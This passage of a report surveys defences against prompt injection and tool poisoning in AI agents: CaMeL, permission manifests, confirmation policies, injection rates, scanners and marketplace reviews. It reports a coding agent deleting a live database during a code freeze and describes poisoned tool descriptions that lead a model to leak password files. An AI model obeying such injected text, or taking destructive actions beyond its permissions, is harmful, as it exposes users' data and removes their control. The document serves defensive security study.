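4. The interpreter keeps a record with each piece of data, showing where it came from and who may receive it. The researchers call these records capabilities. The record for the address shows that it came from an email.
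5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the call against a security policy. If the policy lets private files go only to addresses in the user's contacts or in the request itself, the interpreter stops and asks the user.

Separating the two models blocks the instruction about the password file but not the false address, because the program requested an address. The records and policies are meant to catch that kind of attack.

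The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and workplace chat tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data that tools return. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with what they call provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system. That loss of seven percentage points is fairly small in return for a guarantee that doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack, though CaMeL may handle some tasks badly despite its average.

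One such task is "Deal with whatever Anna asks for in her email." The privileged model can't plan the work without the contents of Anna's email, which it isn't allowed to read. An ordinary agent would read the email and act on it, but a hostile email can exploit that freedom. CaMeL also can't guarantee that the information it handles is true. If the user asks for a summary of the fake email, the quarantined model may produce a misleading one.

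"Provable" means only that the interpreter will enforce its policies, whatever an email contains. If nobody wrote a policy about sending files to new addresses, the budget would still go to the stranger.

Tool descriptions are another limit, and here scanning has a clear role. The privileged model has to read them to write its program, so CaMeL treats them as trusted. If the poisoned converter were still installed, its description could lead the privileged model to write a program that opened the password file and put the contents in the "note" parameter. A strict policy might block the call, but the separation would have failed to keep the attacker's instructions away from the privileged model. A skill's instructions would raise the same problem if the privileged model used them to make its plan. Someone therefore has to check tool descriptions and any such skill instructions before CaMeL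 treats them as trusted.

Microsoft's FIDES also tracks where information comes from and where it may go. PYMNTS reports that it prevents indirect prompt injection deterministically, that is, by fixed rules rather than a model's judgement. Like CaMeL, it depends on someone labelling the sources correctly.

### Permissions, sandboxes and approval

Permission limits restrict what an agent's tools can reach without changing how the agent reasons. AgentBound, by Bühler and colleagues, gives each MCP server a list of permissions called a manifest. The idea comes from Android, where an app has to declare that it needs the camera or the user's location. A program called AgentBox runs the server and blocks any access that isn't on the list.

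Bühler and colleagues describe a malicious Google Maps server. Its description looks innocent, but its code replaces Google's internet address with an attacker's. If the manifest allowed connections only to Google's address, AgentBox would block connections to the attacker's, even if a scanner had missed the change. AgentBox adds an average delay of 0.6 milliseconds, and the developer doesn't have to change the server's code.

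This kind of limit helps less against Tuesday's email, because the tool that sends email needs permission to do so. Bühler and colleagues also exclude attacks that change only the model's reasoning or answers. If a web page led an agent to give its user a false exchange rate, no server would exceed its permissions.

Limits can prevent accidents too. Bühler and colleagues mention a coding agent from the software company Replit that deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. Empty inputs had confused the agent. There was no malicious instruction for a scanner to find, but read-only access would have prevented the deletion.

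A sandbox applies the same principle to the agent's surroundings. If the assistant summarises strangers' emails in an environment without the user's files or a way to send messages, a hostile email can do little more than spoil the summary. But the user presumably connected the file reader and the email sender because they were useful, so a sandbox that removes them makes the assistant much less useful.

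Asking the user before a risky action keeps these abilities available. OpenAI measured the effect of a confirmation policy, a set of instructions telling an agent when to stop and ask, for instance before a purchase. The company tested its models on workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, where a careless agent could easily cause harm:

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol without policy | GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | GPT-6 Astra without policy | GPT-6 Astra with policy |
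|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy helped Sol a great deal, especially with transactions. It made little difference to Astra overall and didn't reduce Astra's rate of data exfiltration. The tests mainly measured carelessness, so they are only indirect evidence about how an agent would respond to a hostile email.

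This policy is only text in the model's instructions, so a model that has accepted a stranger's instructions might also skip the question it was supposed to ask. A host avoids this weakness if it shows a confirmation window with the full message and the recipient before every outgoing email. The window in Invariant Labs' Cursor demonstration did not show all of this.

### Current injection rates

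Most of the recent figures come from tests by Gray Swan, a company that runs public competitions to attack AI agents. Its benchmark reuses attacks from these competitions and measures the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. Anthropic included the results for Claude Opus 5 in the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives these results along with those for rival models. OpenAI published its own results for GPT-6 Astra in September.

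Google has disclosed less. In its launch materials for Gemini 3, it claimed stronger resistance to prompt injection but gave no number, according to the news site VentureBeat. Figures for Gemini 4 come from a public tracker that Gray Swan launched in late 2026, as reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts | Who published the figure |
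|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Anthropic |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | Gray Swan |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (NVIDIA) | 94.3% | Gray Swan |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice in the table with different results, even though OpenAI and Anthropic both used Gray Swan's attacks and allowed 15 attempts. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks from two rounds of competition in early 2026, and Anthropic may have used a different selection or different settings, so small gaps between models in the table mean very little. Sol's results can be used to compare models across the two tests, but only roughly. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's in Anthropic's test, while Astra's was a little under a third of Sol's in OpenAI's,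 which suggests that Opus 5 was more resistant than Astra.

The number of attempts matters as much as the model. Opus 5 failed in 0.2% of single attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 3.0% of the time (1 − 0.998¹⁵), but the reported figure is 2.0%. Opus 4.8 failed in 0.5% of single attempts, and the same calculation gives 7.2%, compared with a reported 5.5%. The reported figures are probably lower because failures cluster in a few scenarios where the model is unusually weak. An attacker who finds one of these scenarios may do much better than the average.

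An attacker can also target many people once each. If a criminal sent one email to 100,000 assistants and 0.2% of them complied, 200 people would lose their passwords. Typical spam is probably less effective than the attacks in Gray Swan's collection, which skilled people wrote, so the real number could be much lower.

Results also vary with the agent's environment. VentureBeat reports that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment without extra safeguards. When the same model operated a graphical interface, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

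Web browsing was a particular weakness until recently. An attacker that adapted to the model's responses succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 across 129 browser environments, before safeguards were applied. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a success rate of zero against Opus 5 across 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks with one trial each, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3% (at 95% confidence).

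Many people use weaker models, often so they can run them on their own computers. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds a rate of 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Removing a poisoned tool description before the model reads it helps users of such models far more than it helps users of Opus 5.

### Can anyone solve prompt injection?

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns in an article by David C that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way that SQL injection was. It advises organisations to reduce the risk and limit the damage instead of waiting for a complete fix. The Decoder reports that OpenAI also acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

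The later rates for Opus 5 indicate that models have become less susceptible to prompt injection since 2025, but a low rate in a test doesn't guarantee safety. Researchers who tailor their attacks to a particular defence have repeatedly broken published defences that looked strong in the original tests. PYMNTS describes an earlier Anthropic result, a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker, as a meaningful risk and not a solved problem.

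CaMeL is also consistent with the pessimists' view. It leaves the quarantined model just as easy to fool but limits what an attacker can achieve by fooling it. The National Cyber Security Centre recommends a similar approach.

### How scanners and classifiers can fail together

A scanner's LLM judge checks the converter's description at installation, and a run-time classifier may check it again when the host loads it. The same attack can get past both, because each uses a model to decide whether text is dangerous, and the text may be written to influence that decision. Some products also use the same components for both checks. MCP-Scan used Invariant Labs' Guardrails to scan tool descriptions and to check live traffic in proxy mode, so wording that got past the scan had a good chance of getting past the proxy too.

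Suppose a scanner and a classifier each miss 10% of poisoned descriptions. If their errors are independent, only 1% get past both. If the classifier misses half of those the scanner missed, 5% get past both. If they miss the same ones, 10% get through and the second check adds nothing. A vendor that measures each check separately can't tell which of these is true.

The agent's model may share the weakness. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan's chief scientist, Zico Kolter, warned that attackers have begun using long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions. If a judge and an agent learned from similar data, the same passage could mislead both.

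The judge does have some advantages. It has no tools, so an attacker who fools it gains only a wrong verdict. Its task is also narrower than the agent's, and text that persuades an agent to open a file won't necessarily persuade a judge that the request is harmless. Using models from different developers for the judge and the agent should make their errors less similar, but not necessarily independent.

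Giving the second check different evidence is probably better. If a reviewer sees only the proposed action, such as "send the password file to an unknown address", and not the email that prompted it, the attacker can influence the reviewer only through that action. An action like this one is hard to make look innocent.

Fixed rules avoid this problem because they give the same answer however the attacker words the message. Examples include a hash comparison, a list of approved recipients, an AgentBox manifest and CaMeL's interpreter. Bühler and colleagues argue that prompt manipulation alone can't circumvent such limits, and they consider guardrails based on language models insufficient by themselves. Fixed rules can still fail if an administrator puts the wrong address on the list or leaves a tool out of the policy, or if the software that enforces the rules has a bug. People can find and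 correct these mistakes, but they can't read through a classifier to see which sentences it will miss.

### Two claims about scanning

Vendors often present scanning as a defence against prompt injection, which is correct for tool descriptions and skills. A poisoned description is a prompt injection, and removing it stops the attack completely, even if the agent's model would have obeyed it. Model training can't offer that certainty. Scanning also addresses the injected text that is hardest for run-time defences to handle, since descriptions and skills are supposed to contain instructions.

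The claim is wrong when applied to prompt injection in general. No scan of the office assistant's tools could have found Tuesday's email, and most of the text an agent reads from strangers comes through emails, web pages and tool results. A scanner is therefore the wrong product for a company worried about hostile emails.

Critics sometimes describe scanning as supply-chain hygiene, meaning routine checks on software from outside suppliers. These checks lower exposure to attacks without making the agent any harder to fool. This is a better description of what most scanners do. Monday's scan left the assistant with one fewer malicious supplier, but its model was still just as likely to follow injected instructions. The description also covers scanning for vulnerable code and password-stealing programs, which has nothing to do with prompt injection.

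Besides lowering exposure, scanning can make run-time defences work better, though it can't replace them. CaMeL and similar designs assume that tool definitions are trustworthy, and a scan can help justify that assumption. A toxic flow analysis can also show which tool most needs an approval step or a limit on recipients before any hostile text arrives.

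## How the product category is developing

In April 2025, a scanner for MCP servers was a free program that a developer ran on one computer. By late 2026, marketplaces were also scanning skills before publication, gateways were scanning new servers, and large companies could buy scanning as one feature of a platform that monitors all their agents.

### From free scanners to company platforms

The first scanners, such as MCP-Scan, were free command-line tools, so developers could try them without asking for a budget. Many products are still free. Agent Security Index, an online catalogue, listed 102 security tools for agents on 20 November 2026, of which 42 were open source.

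A free scanner can earn money for its maker. It introduces developers to a company whose paid products their employers may buy later, and it can supply data about new attacks, as MCP-Scan did by sending tool descriptions to Invariant Labs. It also reports problems, and its maker often sells a product to deal with them. Invariant Labs, for example, offered Guardrails alongside MCP-Scan (SiliconANGLE, *Snyk acquires Invariant Labs to expand AI agent security capabilities*, 2025).

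Skills marketplaces began using security scanning products in 2026. ClawHub adopted VirusTotal in February, and skills.sh added audits by the security companies Gen, Socket and Snyk. Users of a marketplace see the results without installing a scanner, but a short label can mislead them. Snyk's *claude-connect* (2026), an audit of one skill on skills.sh, gives a verdict of "Fail" and a risk level of critical. The skill links to installation scripts that can read and change login tokens stored on a Mac. Snyk explains that this could enable theft if the code is malicious or unreviewed, and advises users to inspect the code and its author. Someone who read only the word "Fail" might think the scripts steal tokens, which the audit doesn't establish.

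Gateways are mainly for organisations with many agents. They are a convenient place for a scanner because new servers have to go through them. Obot's *Best MCP Gateways and AI Agent Security Tools (2026)*, a page by a gateway vendor, describes an open-source project that runs three Cisco scanners whenever someone registers something new. One analyses tool definitions, one looks for injected text and exposed credentials in instruction files, and one checks compliance with a specification for communication between agents. The gateway disables anything that fails. This protects employees who would never read a scan report, but a false alarm can disable a legitimate tool.

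Agent Security Index has six categories of tools. The largest, with 23 tools, consists of platforms that find the agents in use across a company, monitor what they do and enforce rules. The buyer is usually a security department, which may not know what employees have connected to their agents and so needs an inventory first. Scanners share a category of 17 tools with MCP gateways, so products that only scan are a small part of this market.

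### Acquisitions

Snyk (2025) announced on 24 June 2025 that it had bought Invariant Labs, less than 11 weeks after the release of MCP-Scan. Snyk, which sells software that finds vulnerabilities in code, had more than 4,500 customers at the time. Its chief executive, Peter McKay, said the deal would let customers address vulnerabilities in both applications and agents on one platform. Snyk also gained the researchers who had named tool poisoning, and they strengthened its new research division, Snyk Labs.

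On 16 September 2025, the network security company Check Point announced its purchase of Lakera, which was founded in 2021 and had headquarters in Zurich and San Francisco (Check Point, 2025). The companies didn't disclose the price, but Ynetnews' *Check Point acquires Lakera for $300 million to bolster AI security features* gives an estimate of $300 million. The deal has since closed (*Check Point completes acquisition of Lakera to secure the world's AI transformation*). Lakera's main product, Lakera Guard, is now Check Point AI Guardrails. It screens prompts, tool descriptions and tool responses, so a single paid service does some of the work of both a scanner and a run-time classifier.

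Ynetnews lists three similar deals: Cato Networks bought Aim, SentinelOne bought Prompt Security, and Tenable bought Apex. F5, which sells networking and security products, now offers CalypsoAI's technology as F5 AI Guardrails.

Agent Security Index counts 28 of its 102 tools (27%) as acquired or parent-owned. It checks each listing against the vendor's own website and says that no vendor wrote its own ranking. Vendor websites are a reasonable source for whether a product exists and who owns it, but not for how well it works. Entries such as Lakera Guard are marked "Lab: pending", which presumably means the index hasn't tested them yet.

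Prompt Security's *About this Map & Methodology* gives a much lower share, with 27 acquired companies out of 294 (9%). The map counts companies, not tools, and includes only those with a product whose main purpose is to secure AI. Its curator belongs to SentinelOne, which competes with some of the companies on the map. Since each source gives a single count, neither shows whether acquisitions are becoming more common. The map does show that the market is young, as 60% of the companies started between 2023 and 2025.

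A free tool may not last in the same form. Agent Security Index lists LLM Guard, which SkillScan used in the first stage of its checks, as acquired or parent-owned. LLM Guard's maintainers archived it on 9 July 2026 and no longer develop it. The index doesn't give a reason, so the change of ownership may not be the cause. The code is presumably still usable, but it will become less useful as attacks change. MCP-Scan continued after its acquisition under the name Agent Scan, but users now need a Snyk account.

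### Three free scanners from 2026

Three companies launched free scanners for skills in the first half of 2026. Enkrypt AI (2026) released Skill Sentinel in February, Mondoo (2026) released AI Skills Check in April, and Mitiga released Skillgate in June.

| | Skill Sentinel | AI Skills Check | Skillgate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user provides | One skill or a directory of skills | A skill's name, registry or package address | The address of a public GitHub repository |
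| What it inspects | Instructions, other files and compiled programs | Instructions, code, permissions and external interactions | Skills, hooks, instruction files, settings and MCP tool descriptions |
| Main methods | Several AI agents, plus VirusTotal | Patterns, a classifier, analysis of meaning and "deep inspection" | More than 80 rules, syntax trees and an LLM judge |
| What the company sells | Guardrails, attack simulations and an MCP gateway | A managed service for fixing vulnerabilities | Run-time security for cloud services and AI |

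Skillgate covers the widest range of files. It could flag a malicious hook or a harmful line in CLAUDE.md even if the project contained no skills. It ties each scan to a specific commit, so users can tell which version it examined. However, it works on public repositories, and many companies keep their instruction files private.

Mondoo's AI Skills Check lets users look up a skill before they download it. It compares what the skill claims to do with what Mondoo thinks it does. Mondoo says its "deep inspection" examines the skill's actual behaviour but doesn't say whether this involves running the skill. If the scanner only reads the files, it is predicting behaviour and could be wrong.

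According to Enkrypt AI, Skill Sentinel reads every file in full and looks for attacks that depend on several files. It also checks compiled programs against VirusTotal's records of known malware.

All three companies make claims about detection, but their announcements include no outside tests that support them. Enkrypt AI says its scanner catches sophisticated attacks, Mondoo says its classifier detects threats that don't match known patterns, and Mitiga gives each file one of four verdicts, from "Clean" to "Dangerous". None of them reports recall or a false positive rate. The table can therefore help a user choose a scanner that reads the right files, but it can't help them choose the most accurate one.

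### How Anthropic reviews connectors

AI companies also decide which tools to list in their own products. Anthropic's Connectors Directory is a catalogue of MCP servers, or "connectors", for use with Claude. According to Anthropic's *Review criteria*, the company automatically scans each submitted server for compliance with its policy and lists it by default as a "Community" connector. It may then select especially useful connectors for a slower review, in which people test whether each tool works. Connectors that pass get the label "Verified".

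The criteria prohibit tool descriptions that tell Claude to call outside tools the user didn't ask for, interfere with its use of other tools, or make it behave in ways unrelated to the tool's job. The poisoned currency converter clearly breaks the last rule, but a note about three-letter currency codes should be acceptable. Anthropic's directory policy (2026) also bans hidden instructions and requires descriptions to match what the tools do.

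Some rules limit the damage a tool could do, whatever its description contains. Anthropic normally doesn't accept connectors that transfer money. It also rejects tools that both read and change data, so developers have to provide separate tools and label them correctly. Claude can run a read-only tool without asking the user each time, but it always asks before using a destructive one. If a developer labelled a destructive tool as read-only, the user might get no warning, so this protection depends partly on how well Anthropic checks the labels.

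Anthropic warns users that "Verification isn't a security audit". Its explanation of the labels adds that the Verified label reflects Anthropic's judgment of a connector at the time of review, and that the developer still controls the tools. But another version of the page, *Connector verification*, says the review covers "quality and security". The detailed criteria support the warning, because the extra step for a Verified connector tests whether its tools work.

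A Community connector's tools get the same access to a user's data as a Verified connector's. Claude can recommend connectors during a conversation, and every connector in the directory is automatically eligible, so Claude could recommend one that nobody at Anthropic has tested by hand. A user could easily mistake that recommendation for an endorsement.

Anthropic promises ongoing reviews of listed software, but its policy doesn't specify how often. According to the documentation, when a server moves to a new address, existing users stay connected to the old one, and Claude shows the connector as a custom one until they remove it and add the new version. This prevents the directory from silently moving users to a different server, but it doesn't help if a developer changes a tool's description without moving the server.

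The official MCP registry, which is open to servers for any MCP client, requires publishers to prove that they control their domain. Anthropic's directory doesn't require this technical proof, though its policy makes developers responsible for confirming that they own or control the domains their software uses. Proof of domain control makes impersonation harder but doesn't show that the publisher is honest.

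Anthropic has a similar arrangement for Claude Code plugins. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic launches official Claude Code plugin directory on GitHub* (2026) reports that every submission goes through automated screening and that plugins that pass a stricter human review get an "Anthropic Verified" badge. Anthropic also warns that listed plugins may load software that nobody has verified.

Some organisations also do their own reviews. Dartmouth, an American university, treats every Claude connector as a new route for data and assesses its security before anyone can use it. Once the university has approved a connector, others can install it without another review unless its scope changes. Central review saves staff and students from judging connectors themselves, but someone has to notice when a connector's scope changes.

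### How OpenAI handles changed tools

On 17 December 2025, OpenAI announced that developers could submit ChatGPT apps for review (*Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*, 2025). Its directory now offers plugins for ChatGPT and Codex, and each plugin can contain an MCP connection, skills or both.

OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* describes a stricter process than Anthropic's for Community connectors. Developers must verify their identity and, if they have a remote MCP server, prove that they control its domain. Automated checks examine the skills and tool definitions, and then a review team assesses the plugin. For plugins with an MCP connection, the developer supplies five test cases in which the plugin should work and three in which it shouldn't act, and a test account if users have to log in. OpenAI doesn't accept plugins with hooks in its public directory.

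OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* prohibit tool descriptions that request secrets, conceal behaviour or are meant to make the model choose one plugin over another. The guidelines also require each operation to be a separate tool with its own description. Otherwise, a developer could submit one general-purpose tool for review and then use it to offer operations that OpenAI never examined.

OpenAI scans a public plugin's MCP server every day. Suppose OpenAI approved the currency converter with a harmless description, and the developer then added a demand for the user's passwords. ChatGPT would keep using the approved description while OpenAI checked the new one. If the automated checks flagged the change, OpenAI would hold it back, and the developer could correct it or appeal to the review team. If the checks missed the problem, the new description could go live without anyone having read it. New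 tools stay unavailable until OpenAI approves them.

This is similar to tool pinning, except that OpenAI, rather than the user, decides whether to accept a change. Users don't have to assess alerts about trivial changes, such as spelling corrections, but they depend on OpenAI's checks to catch harmful ones.

OpenAI's earlier process relied less on automation. In *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, a thread on the company's developer forum, jbrodriguez asked why a small change to a tool's description hadn't appeared in ChatGPT. The reply explained that ChatGPT used a reviewed snapshot, so the developer had to submit a new version for approval. The current process lets honest developers fix mistakes faster, but people review fewer changes.

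Neither process prevents changes to the program behind a tool's description. *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, another forum discussion, explains that ChatGPT used the saved tool definitions but sent calls to the developer's live server. Tool pinning has the same gap, because the program can change while the description stays the same.

### Risk lists and testing guidelines

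Scanner vendors often classify their findings using public lists of risks. OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes lists for language models and for agents. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, and ATT&CK, which covers attacks on computer systems in general. Mondoo uses ATLAS and OWASP's list for language models, while Mitiga uses ATLAS, ATT&CK and OWASP's list for agents.

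Common names for security problems, such as OWASP's categories, help a security team compare reports from different products and assign each problem to the right people. But a reference to an OWASP category in a scanner's findings shows only that the scanner looks for that kind of problem. A scanner could cover every category and still miss most attacks in each one. OWASP also publishes guides to security products. BriefGlance's *OWASP Expands AI Security Playbook for Autonomous Agentic Systems* describes them as mapping the stages of an AI application's life. These guides can help a company find a product, but they don't measure its accuracy.

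The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include security vendors and testing laboratories, has come closer to a common test. It adopted guidelines for testing agentic security products on 2 September 2026 (AMTSO, *Documents*). According to AMTSO (2026), these were the first guidelines from its AI security working group.

The June draft, AMTSO's *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026), covers malicious tools, skills and MCP servers as well as attacks that arrive while an agent is working. A test of the poisoned converter under these guidelines would go roughly like this:

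1. The tester runs the attack without the security product. If the agent doesn't leak the passwords, the attack can't count as one that the product missed.
2. The tester turns on the product, repeats the attack and records whether the product detected it, prevented it or did neither.
3. If the model refuses to follow the malicious instruction, the tester records this separately and gives the product no credit unless it caused the refusal.
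4. The tester also runs harmless tasks to measure false alarms. If the results vary between runs, the tester repeats the test and reports the range of outcomes.

The third step matters because the newest models resist most injected instructions. Without it, a weak product could look effective just because the tester paired it with a strong model. AMTSO also wants testers to avoid relying too heavily on attacks from any single vendor and to disclose the product's version and settings.

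A scanner that only gives warnings could do badly under this scheme. If Agent Scan flagged the converter but the user ignored the report and lost the passwords, the result would be "detected but not prevented". A gateway that ran the same scanner and refused to register the converter would get credit for prevention. The scheme fairly measures how well each arrangement protects the user, but it doesn't isolate the scanner's accuracy. To measure accuracy, testers still need a large set of skills and servers that people have labelled.

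Security vendors helped write the guidelines. Three of the 14 contributing members work for Gen Digital, and others work for F-Secure, OPSWAT and Avira. Their expertise is useful, but they may prefer rules that suit their own products. The group also includes testing organisations such as AV-TEST. Under the draft, testers should judge a product by how well it protects users, whatever its technical design.

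The guidelines describe how to run a test but don't certify any product. The open-source benchmark *MCPSEC* has 64 test cases for MCP gateways, but a gateway's score wouldn't show how well a scanner reads skills. Scanner buyers don't yet seem to have an independent certification or a widely accepted benchmark. SecurityBrief UK reports that NSS Labs, a testing company, has called for independent, adversarial testing of AI security products in a market where vendors' claims can be hard to verify.

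### Incentives of vendors and marketplaces

Buyers often rely on figures from companies that sell protection because there are no common tests. Mondoo said in its launch announcement that researchers had found 1,184 malicious skills on ClawHub, but didn't name the researchers or explain how they counted. Koi, by contrast, published the names of the first 341 malicious skills it reported.

Mitiga announced Skillgate along with results from its own study of more than 50,000 instruction files. The company says the study lasted six months but dates it from April to June. It found more than 1,230 keys and tokens in configuration files, which is a fairly objective result. It also found settings that sent Claude's traffic through third-party proxies, which it described as attacker-controlled. That claim is harder to judge from outside, since many organisations have legitimate reasons to use a proxy.

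Adversa AI, which sells AI security products, reports that 98 of 100 popular agents were critically vulnerable by default. It links this to the lethal trifecta, which many agents need to do useful work. The figure may therefore reflect what popular agents can do more than how easy they are to attack. Adversa AI also says that outsiders can't verify 83% of vendors' security claims, but that figure comes from an assessment of agents and doesn't apply directly to scanners.

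These companies may still be right about the threats, and they often have data that independent researchers lack. Their figures are more useful when they publish the items they counted and the rules they used.

Marketplaces have mixed incentives for screening tools. A larger catalogue attracts users, and strict screening shrinks the catalogue and annoys honest developers. But a marketplace that distributes malware can lose users' trust, as OpenClaw presumably realised when it brought in VirusTotal. Anthropic's directory terms allow it to remove any software at any time and for any reason, so it can act quickly against a malicious connector. The terms don't show how often it does so. Marketplaces' screening would be easier to judge if they published how many tools they reject and remove, and why.

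### The compromise of Trivy

Attackers also target security products. Thoughtworks describes research by the security company Wiz on TeamPCP, a group that compromised the widely used security scanner Trivy in 2026. The group also attacked LiteLLM, a gateway that gives software access to language models. In each case, attackers began using stolen credentials within hours and then explored the victims' cloud systems.

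Trivy mainly checks conventional software, but the same danger applies to scanners for agents. Developers run these scanners on computers that contain source code and passwords. They also expect them to open many files, so if an attacker added malicious code to a new version, its behaviour might not look unusual.

Thoughtworks recommends running developer tools without unnecessary administrator rights, keeping everyday work separate from live systems, and using short-lived credentials limited to what each task requires. A company could also run its scanner in a sandbox with copies of the skills and tool definitions but no passwords. A compromised scanner might still give false results, but an attacker would have far less to steal.
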